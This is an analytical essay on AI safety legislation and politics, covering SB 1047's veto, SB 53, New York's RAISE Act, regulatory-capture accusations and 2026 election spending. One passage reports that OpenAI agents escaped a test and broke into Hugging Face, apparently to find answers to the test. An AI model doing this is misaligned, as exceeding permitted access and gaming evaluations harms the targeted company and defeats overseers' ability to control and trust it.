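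In August, eight Californian members of Congress, including the Silicon Valley Democrats Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, described this as an unusual intervention in a state bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed the bill. Astral Codex Ten speculates about Pelosi's AI shares and about a rivalry with Wiener over her seat in Congress, but has no evidence that either influenced her.

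The congressional letter and Pelosi's statement both relied on an opinion article in Fortune by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI". Li was a scientific authority the politicians could cite, and their opposition gave Newsom support from within the Democratic Party. All four of the bill's authors listed on LegiScan are Democrats, so opposition from senior Democrats probably mattered more than any venture capital firm's objections.

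### Objections to the text

Some opponents objected to what the bill required, and liability worried them most. Companies did not want to pay for harm that strangers caused with their models. Supporters could answer that Californian law already holds people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. Still, companies were right that it raised their legal risk. It added a good deal to existing law by letting the state act before anyone was hurt, requiring executives to sign for their company's compliance, and allowing courts to award punitive damages.

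Open models raised a harder problem because anyone can download and alter them. Li argued that requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would in effect destroy open-source AI. The final text does not support that, because the requirement covered only models the developer controlled, not copies on other people's computers.

The duty of care went further, requiring developers to take reasonable care that altered copies of their models did not pose an unreasonable risk either. A company can't recall a model after releasing it, so it would have had to think hard before releasing one that came close to posing such a risk. Critics saw this as a threat to open research, while supporters saw it as the purpose of the bill. Astral Codex Ten argued that if terrorists adapt an open model to build a weapon, there is little use in regulating the terrorists.

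The bill's definition of an altered copy covered fine-tuning below the computing limit only if it cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out cheap fine-tuning, the kind critics feared developers would have to answer for. The gap appears to be a drafting error, and it suggests that neither side had settled how the bill would treat open models.

Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank's review of state bills, reports that critics expected the computing limit to go out of date. It could end up covering routine models while missing smaller ones that more efficient training had made dangerous. The bill partly addressed this by letting a state agency revise the computing limit every year from 2027, but the agency could not lower the $100 million floor on training cost. Routine models would therefore have stayed exempt as computing became cheaper, but so would a dangerous model that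 cost $20 million to train.

### Objections to the backers

Other opponents attacked the people behind the bill, and many called it an attempt by the big AI companies to capture their regulator. Supporters replied that three of the biggest, OpenAI, Meta and Google, opposed it, but the accusation persisted.

The charge against Hendrycks was more specific. He held shares in an AI safety company, and SB 1047 would have required every covered developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The company could plausibly have profited from the market this created for safety services. Hendrycks gave up the shares, which the blog Astral Codex Ten values at about $20 million and treats as proof of his integrity. Giving them up is good evidence that he was not motivated by money. But the critics had found a real conflict of interest, and he could have avoided the dispute by giving up the shares before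 the campaign began.

Li had a similar conflict of interest, because Andreessen Horowitz was one of the backers of the AI start-up she had founded, which was worth more than $1 billion. According to an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, neither Fortune nor the politicians who cited Li mentioned this. The investment doesn't prove that Li's argument was insincere, and plenty of academics without such ties disliked the bill. But the people who thought Hendrycks's shares were relevant should have thought the same about Li's funding. Hendrycks gave up about $20 million to answer the charge, whereas Li lost no money, and Newsom named her to a new group of AI advisers on the day of the veto.

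Li's conflict was arguably worse for the public debate, because readers of the article and the letter did not know about it. The risk for funders is that opponents will search a sponsor's finances for conflicts of interest, and pointing to a similar conflict on the other side does little to limit the damage.

### Newsom's reasons

The California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Governor Newsom criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give people a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored where companies used a model and whether the model handled sensitive data or important decisions. He wanted rules based on evidence.

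Newsom therefore took up one of the objections to the text, about its size limits, but sided with those who wanted more models covered. The Carnegie Endowment records critics who worried about missing small but capable models, so Astral Codex Ten goes too far in doubting that anyone actually held this view. But the companies lobbying for a veto were not asking Newsom to regulate more models.

Newsom agreed with Wiener on two other points. He wrote that there was a problem to solve and that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing, whereas his congressional allies wanted federal rules.

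Newsom's veto message does not mention effective altruism, Hendrycks or anyone's donors. He may not have given his real reasons, and Astral Codex Ten argues that he was repaying Conway and other allies, though the evidence is circumstantial. If that is right, the investors' money and friendship defeated the bill, and the sponsors' funding had little to do with it. Attacks on the backers may have helped opponents recruit people or sounded persuasive in private, but nothing in the public record suggests that they decided the outcome, so it is hard to blame much of the veto on the sponsors' funders.

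### From the expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, the three co-sponsors said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that supporters would keep working on AI safety laws. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had criticised SB 1047, advised them to split the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and predicted that a serious effort on any one of these would produce something sensible.

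Newsom meanwhile commissioned a report on how to regulate the most powerful models. Li led the work with Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. The final report, published in June 2025, still called for transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. It compared what AI companies know about their own models with what tobacco companies had known, and concealed, about lung cancer.

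Wiener already had a new bill, SB 53, which the Senate had passed 37 to 0. Three weeks after the report came out, he expanded the bill to follow its recommendations (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Further amendments in early September 2025 weakened it by dropping outside audits, which were to begin in 2030, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said these amendments were meant to address the opposition's concerns.

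SB 53 passed its final votes by 57 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, according to Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

Safety donors stayed involved. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project, another group in Tallinn's 2025 round, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. Anthropic supported the bill, and its support later helped make the company a target of the White House. If the sponsors' funding had sunk SB 1047, it should have caused trouble for SB 53 too. The comparison is imperfect because SB 53 had a weaker text and the backing of the governor's own experts, but it suggests that what a bill requires matters more to its chances than who funds its sponsors.

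### What was lost and what was gained

SB 1047 would have forbidden companies to release a model that was too dangerous. SB 53, by the same author and on the same subject, instead requires companies to explain how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training | Over 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
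| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Large developers publish how they assess and manage the risk |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if the incident raises the risk of critical harm | Within 15 days, mostly after actual harm; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
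| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |

For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation, while SB 53 allows at most $1 million. SB 53 also has narrower whistleblower protections. SB 1047 would have protected any employee who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even from a model too small for the bill's other rules. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for protection.

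SB 53 has some provisions that SB 1047 lacked. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use only internally. Members of the public can report incidents, and from 2027 the state must produce yearly summaries of the reports with the companies' names removed. SB 53 also has no $100 million minimum training cost, so a developer that trains a very large model for less still has to report on it.

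The veto may have delayed state AI policy less than supporters think. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped it up by about two years, but the bill's audits and its penalties for harmful violations would have started on 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. The bill would have required safety protocols earlier, probably in 2025. The larger loss was in what the state could require of companies.

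### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

That loss became visible in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Companies must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, according to the public broadcaster KQED, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that raise catastrophic risk, but only outside such evaluations.

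Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, and the bill's text supports him fairly well. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had asked for, and a critical failure of the controls on a model. It had no exception for evaluations. But the incident also had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. OpenAI could have argued that breaking into one company to find the answers to a test fell well short of that.

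The audits might have made more difference than the reporting rule. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the incident only because OpenAI let them, and they had to accept its terms. They examined an 18-day period, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, and agreed not to judge how well the company had responded. An auditor under SB 1047 would have been entitled to see unredacted documents and required to assess the company's internal controls. It is unclear whether an annual audit would have caught the problem beforehand.

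The incident has changed some positions. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has since called for a stronger SB 53. Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the earlier bill, and Khanna still wants federal regulation. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that Newsom signed legislation on independent audits in September 2026. That suggests California is now more willing to accept an idea from SB 1047 that the industry once succeeded in removing.

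### New York and other states

State assemblyman Alex Bores wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and borrows much of SB 53. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), both laws use thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and both define catastrophic risk as starting at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage.

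The RAISE Act is stricter in some respects. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, the same deadline as in SB 1047, and must register with a new state office. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). However, the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public will not see them.

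New York has also begun preparing to enforce the law. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026. Announcing the hire, Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could require safeguards such as a "kill switch", the kind of shutdown requirement that Li had called fatal to open-source AI (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

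Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists comparable bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, although the federal government opposes state rules. Wiener has proposed SB 53 as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

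Whether the fight over SB 1047 set policy back depends on the starting point. Safety advocates lost a great deal compared with the bill that the legislature passed in August 2024. The Carnegie Endowment found that state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, and other states copied the weaker law, including its compromises. But advocates have gained ground since 2023, when no state had a law of this kind. Three states now have one, including two of the country's largest. By that measure, SB 1047 does not meet the definition of backlash as far as state law is concerned.

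The new laws also create new ties that critics can point to. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists jobs its writers have taken since they worked on it. Two are now at Coefficient Giving and a third is at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports. Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group that Newsom appointed after the veto, is now at Anthropic.

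## The charge of regulatory capture and the evidence for it

Opponents of SB 1047 called it regulatory capture, and critics of the Washington fellowships used much the same language, but they meant different things by it. Some accuse leading AI companies of wanting safety rules because the rules would burden their rivals. Others accuse donors of winning over officials by placing like-minded staff beside them. Critics also complain that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm AI is already causing. Evidence for one of these accusations does little to support the others.

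### Where the accusations come from

The accusation about rivals goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competition. An established firm gains a lot from a licensing rule that keeps newcomers out, while each customer loses too little to fight it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle added that such rules tend to have two kinds of supporter, whom he called bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers backed them because they sold more when the shops closed. In the AI version of the accusation, donors who worry about catastrophe are the Baptists and the big AI companies are the bootleggers. Donors can't answer it by showing that they are sincere, because rules backed for sincere reasons can still protect big companies from competition.

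The accusation about staff draws on what the legal scholar James Kwak called "cultural capture". To explain why financial regulators were so lenient before the 2008 crisis, he argued that officials can adopt an industry's outlook without taking a bribe or hoping for a job, because they identify with its people, look up to them or move in the same circles. Donors aren't an industry, but *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites definitions of capture that also cover special-interest groups and "intellectual, ideological, or political forms of dominance".

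Critics who wanted tougher rules for the industry, many of them on the left, made all of these accusations before the Trump administration did. The privacy movement had already objected to Eric Schmidt's funding of White House staff, and Deborah Raji had objected to licences. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* sets out to rebut, urged people to stop talking about doomsday when AI already posed risks. Critics on the left still make the case. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

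Outsiders can check each accusation against different evidence:

| Accusation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading companies want rules that burden rivals | They lobby for rules that cost smaller firms more, such as licences | The rules exempt smaller firms, or the leading companies lobby against them |
| Donors win over officials through like-minded staff | Offices with funded advisers move towards the donor's position and similar offices do not | Both kinds of office take the same positions, or the advisers disagree with each other |
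| Talk of catastrophe draws attention from present harms | Concern about present harms falls, or lawmakers drop bills on them | People worry about both, and lawmakers act on both |

### Do safety rules protect the leading companies?

Stigler's theory fits best when the cost of compliance keeps small firms out of a market. The state laws that safety groups have backed mostly exempt small firms, and those in California and New York both have a $500 million revenue threshold. A start-up below the threshold gains a slight advantage, because its biggest competitors have obligations that it doesn't.

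A law that exempts start-ups could still favour the largest companies over medium-sized competitors just above its revenue threshold. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.02% for one that takes in $50 billion. The $10 million figure is hypothetical, and publishing a safety framework probably costs less.

The companies' lobbying is better evidence, because they know what the rules would cost them. A company that expected SB 1047 to shut out its competitors should have welcomed it, but most of the leading developers opposed it or, like Anthropic, hesitated to support it. xAI, which supported the bill, was a challenger to those developers.

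The evidence for the accusation is stronger on licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators that a new agency should license the most powerful models. Congressional staff had received a licensing plan from Jeff Alstott at RAND a few weeks earlier. For a while, a leading company and a safety grantee were asking for the same barrier to entry, as Yandle's theory would predict. But neither Biden's order nor the California bills included licensing, and OpenAI opposed the bill that came closest to restricting releases.

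#### What experts on AI policy expected

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the best study of the question, defines capture as a policy outcome that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a company that lobbies for a good law, or lobbies unsuccessfully for a bad one, has not captured policy.

In January and February 2024, researchers held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with AI policy experts, including current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and foundation grantmakers. They did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They promised anonymity, since most lobbying happens in private, and showed each expert a list of ways in which companies influence policy.

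Most of the experts feared industry would get weak rules or none at all. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and in two of them the expert doubted it was happening. One said AI developers had not yet made their products profitable, so they had no market to protect. The other thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer described a subtler possibility, in which a large company has its existing practices written into law so that competitors must pay to match them while it pays nothing extra. SB 53 would fit this description fairly well, since Anthropic published a safety framework before the law required one.

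Agenda-setting was the most common channel of influence and came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy was next, with 13. Companies usually used agenda-setting to oppose regulation, telling policymakers that rules would make the US lose the race with China or would damage open-source software. Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

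Part of this evidence is out of date. Anthropic is now a listed company worth more than a trillion dollars, so the argument that developers have no market to protect no longer holds. But the cost of training still keeps most competitors out, whatever the law requires. The study's sample was small and not random, and it covered only companies, so the study can't clear donors of the charge. Wei was a fellow at RAND, whose Technology and Security Policy Center backed the work and has received money from Open Philanthropy. A critic of safety funding could fairly call that a conflict of interest, although researchers with no such tie also found that companies mainly want weaker rules.

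*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods of capture into 27 types, such as lobbying, hiring former officials and ignoring existing law, and reports 249 instances in 100 news articles about AI regulation. Two people read each article separately and chose exactly the same types for only 21 of them before settling their differences. About half the articles also contained an argument that served to justify the companies' influence, most often that regulation stifles innovation or that it is red tape. The researchers are strong critics of the industry and picked 25 of the articles from their own collection, so the total is weak evidence of how common capture is. But if companies were using safety rules against rivals, critics this determined would probably have found more cases of it.

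*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but says technology companies have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for protection against competitors in recent decades. It warns instead that other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers and media companies, would try to sway the regulator.

Accusations of capture can also serve the accuser's interests. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a LessWrong post, uses that term for complaining about capture in order to block rules. Wei and colleagues doubted the sincerity of some corporate accusers, including Andreessen Horowitz, and cited research on Boston, where talk of capture helped justify deregulating taxis. The AI industry has had influence against regulation. In May, Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*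 that opponents of regulation had succeeded at the White House.

### The White House against Anthropic

Vice President JD Vance suggested early in 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay arguing that people should stop pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle*. He also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory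 capture"*.

Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, described an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country". Krishnan also said that effective altruists and the safety lobby had long sided with the left and were angry at losing influence.

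Clark called Sacks's accusation "perplexing", and a week later Amodei published a long statement. Much of it was about loyalty. Amodei mentioned a $200 million defence contract, praised Trump's AI plan and quoted Vance with approval, none of which bears on whether Anthropic wanted to burden its rivals. The relevant part defended SB 53 as a practical step that spared start-ups while Congress did nothing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*.

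The revenue threshold is a good answer to the claim about start-ups. Sacks could still have argued that SB 53 suited Anthropic better than other large developers, since Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it. But blaming Anthropic for state AI legislation gets the order of events wrong. Scott Wiener was already drafting AI safety legislation in 2023, and Anthropic hesitated over the bill that started the fight.

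Krishnan's claim about strategy had better support. Other states did copy California, and Wiener has proposed SB 53 as a national standard. But the process was open, with public hearings and two recorded votes on the bill. Opponents of state laws had meanwhile sought a ten-year ban on them from Congress, so both sides were trying to settle the question nationally.

Defenders on both sides had a stake in the dispute. Sacks came from an industry that invests in start-ups. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", is a partner at a firm that had invested in it. Hoffman had also opposed SB 1047, which suggests that an investor can support a safety-minded company without supporting safety laws.

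Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks repeated the accusation in August. In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down voluntarily and leave the rest to product liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The companies had disliked liability more than anything else in SB 1047.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei published a plan for federal law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists its main proposals: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. The plan would also let the government block training or releases. Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious regulatory capture. He objected that the rules impose "fixed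 costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The accusation is more plausible now than it was in 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called for limits that day, so the leading companies no longer look like opponents of regulation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had noted in July that these companies have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which most start-ups lack. A power to block releases is also much closer to a licence than anything in SB 53.

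Several details of the plan count against the accusation, since a company seeking protection from competitors could find ways to get it that harm it less. The waiting period mostly hurts the leading companies, whose models are good enough to help build their successors. Amodei would also be giving power over Anthropic's products to an administration that has attacked the company for more than a year. And Anthropic has already taken on some of the burden by delaying the first stage of training its next model for six weeks.

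A lot depends on how small a model the law would cover, and Amodei's critics have conflicting objections on this point. Safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and alter. Covering these models would justify Sacks's complaint about custom models, but exempting them would leave the gap for which Newsom criticised SB 1047.

Some safety campaigners don't want AI companies involved in regulation at all. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "regulation should never come from industry" and compared the companies to players who want to referee their own match. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) found that few people trust either the industry or safety advocates who come from inside it. This distrust is a problem for donors with ties to the companies.

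### Funders' ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, took a seat on OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the partnership and the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety to be more valuable than the money itself. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky.

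The Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board that year and went to work for Anthropic in 2025. Moskovitz and Tallinn, the two biggest long-standing safety donors, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, so they have closer ties to AI companies than the origins of their fortunes suggest. Moskovitz moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025, which reduces any private gain, but the nonprofit's assets would still rise and fall with Anthropic's value.

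These ties show that the funders had access to the companies and, in Anthropic's case, a financial interest, but not that the interest shaped the grants. Open Philanthropy started funding AI safety in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed, so the investment can't explain the origin of Open Philanthropy's views. Open Philanthropy's connection to OpenAI also didn't stop a grantee's advocacy arm from sponsoring SB 1047, which OpenAI opposed.

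Anthropic is the harder case, because it and safety funders have often taken the same positions, such as favouring transparency laws and stricter controls on chip exports. Either a shared worldview or a shared financial interest would produce this pattern, so the most informative cases are those where their positions differed. One is the early version of SB 1047, whose sponsors pressed ahead while Anthropic was still asking for changes. A funder that never backed a rule Anthropic disliked would be much easier to accuse of capture.

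### Have donors won over officials?

Cultural capture is difficult to test because it looks like persuasion. If an adviser convinces a senator that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, a critic may see an ideology taking over the office, while the adviser sees a senator learning something. A fair test would compare offices that took funded fellows with similar offices that didn't. If only the first group changed position, that would be evidence of influence, though some offices may ask for a fellow because they are already changing their minds. The evidence on Horizon's fellows and on RAND's part in Biden's order is much weaker than such a comparison would provide.

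Wei and colleagues asked experts about all of Kwak's mechanisms. In seven interviews, experts worried that officials defer to people with technical or social status, which mainly benefits company executives. None thought US officials identified with the AI industry the way financial regulators had identified with banks. The experts disagreed about how much the movement of staff between government and industry mattered. This movement can also feed suspicion in both directions. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Sacks took Anthropic's hiring of three Biden officials as a sign that the company would not go along with his agenda.

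Foundation money alone is weak evidence of capture, because critics of the industry depend on it too. Birhane's laboratory, for example, lists grants from the MacArthur Foundation and from funders in the network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes fast and the big companies know far more than the government. Those conditions are also a reason to want advisers whom the companies don't pay.

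### Does talk of catastrophe draw attention from present harms?

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this accusation forcefully in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a German watchdog group. Tobacco companies defended themselves by calling for more research into harms that scientists had already found. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives use a new tactic, warning of enormous future dangers that make present ones such as discrimination and deepfakes look small. Official documents on AI from Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2021 did not mention societal collapse. By September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the executives' warning about extinction while praising the industry's voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril writes that she later pushed to water down much of the EU's AI Act.

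The sequence is suggestive, but other arguments did more to weaken the Act. Birhane and colleagues trace the weakening to the industry's calls for "simplification", and none of the 11 recurring justifications they found in the news was about catastrophe. The version the EU adopted in 2024 also kept its rules on present harms, such as biased hiring software, and added duties for the most capable models. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives simply noticed that the story worked than that they plotted.

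In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments in which a total of 10,800 people saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Participants worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe, and reading about catastrophe did not make them worry less about those harms.

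Funding work on existential risk may be an ineffective way for donors to draw public attention away from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, messages about risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least.

However, a survey that shows the public a few headlines is weak evidence of how years of lobbying affect legislators. A committee that spends its hearings on bioweapons has fewer left for privacy. California's record is reassuring. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, several of them about deepfakes and misinformation, according to his office. Congress has less time for AI, but in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI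 fakes. By contrast, VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slower pace, in September 2026, the call had still not led to any new laws.

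## Industry election money and legal pressure on safety groups

Unlike accusations of capture, which cost almost nothing, countermobilisation takes money, and the opponents of AI safety laws had plenty in the 2026 midterms. Their main organisation raised more than twice as much for its super PACs as Tallinn's fund recommended for all its causes in 2025.

Election money can influence legislators before anybody spends it. A state senator who sees a group with $30 million in the bank attack one colleague may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. The group needs only one or two public fights to make the threat credible to hundreds of politicians, so its election record is a poor measure of its influence.

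### Leading the Future

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million, according to Fortune (2025). It wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override state laws.

Four people have provided almost all of Leading the Future's reported money. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, puts the total raised by the group's super PACs at $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm led the loudest campaign against SB 1047, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Ron Conway, another opponent of SB 1047, gave $500,000 through his investment firm.

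In April 2026, Leading the Future claimed a higher total, saying that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference probably consists of pledges that had not yet arrived and money for its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

Leading the Future's founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and the two groups share a strategist. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as collecting a huge sum, punishing candidates who want strict rules, and rewarding friends in both parties. Leading the Future therefore has one super PAC for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. In October it added a third for candidates who support data centres.

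According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network also made its spending hard to follow by paying more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group says this breaks federal disclosure rules.

### The money on the safety side

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) advocacy group, is the main rival to Leading the Future. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded it. Like Leading the Future, it has a super PAC for each party. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July.

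Anthropic (2026) says that neither gift may be used to influence any candidate's election. But if Public First Action would have paid for public education anyway, Anthropic's $40 million frees other donors' money for campaign advertising. The group had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only $20 million of that, so at least $60 million came from others.

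Most of those donors are anonymous. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million directly from Public First Action. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues for more openness. The secrecy makes it easy to allege hidden influence, and safety advocates who demand openness from AI companies are badly placed to defend that secrecy.

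Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that tech workers and unions launched in June 2026, had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and advocacy group combined by October. Curi counted $48 million in election spending by safety groups and individual donors by then.

People often add up these totals wrongly because some of them overlap. The biggest source of error is the $180 million that Campaign Legal Center attributed to the AI industry, which includes Anthropic's spending. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total of $79 million for both sides across 68 House and Senate seats.

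| Total | What it covers | Anthropic's $40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Over $180 million (Campaign Legal Center, September) | Gifts by AI companies, their leaders and investors, on both sides | Included |
| $80.8 million (Citation Needed) | Raised by Leading the Future's super PACs | Not included |
| Over $80 million (Axios, June) | Raised by Public First Action for all purposes | First $20 million only |
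| $48 million (Curi, October) | Spent on elections by safety groups and donors | Unstated, but the gifts' terms should exclude it |
| $79 million (Stan, November) | Spent on congressional races by AI super PACs on both sides | The gifts' terms should exclude it |

Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to a super PAC, and Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, gave $100,000. The election totals therefore include gifts from people at Anthropic, though the company itself should not appear in them.

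White's tracker attributes $37.6 million of election spending to Leading the Future. If the $79 million total is comparable, other groups, mostly on the safety side, spent about $41 million. On that basis, the side asking for regulation spent at least as much on candidates, although press coverage in June had contrasted a $5 million group of tech workers with a $100 million industry fund.

### The Bores race

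Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for Congress in 2026 in the 12th District, a safely Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him, nearly all of its spending against candidates that cycle.

Three safety-minded super PACs spent nearly $19 million supporting Bores, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026), about $15 million of it from the Public First network. On 23 June he finished a close second in the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

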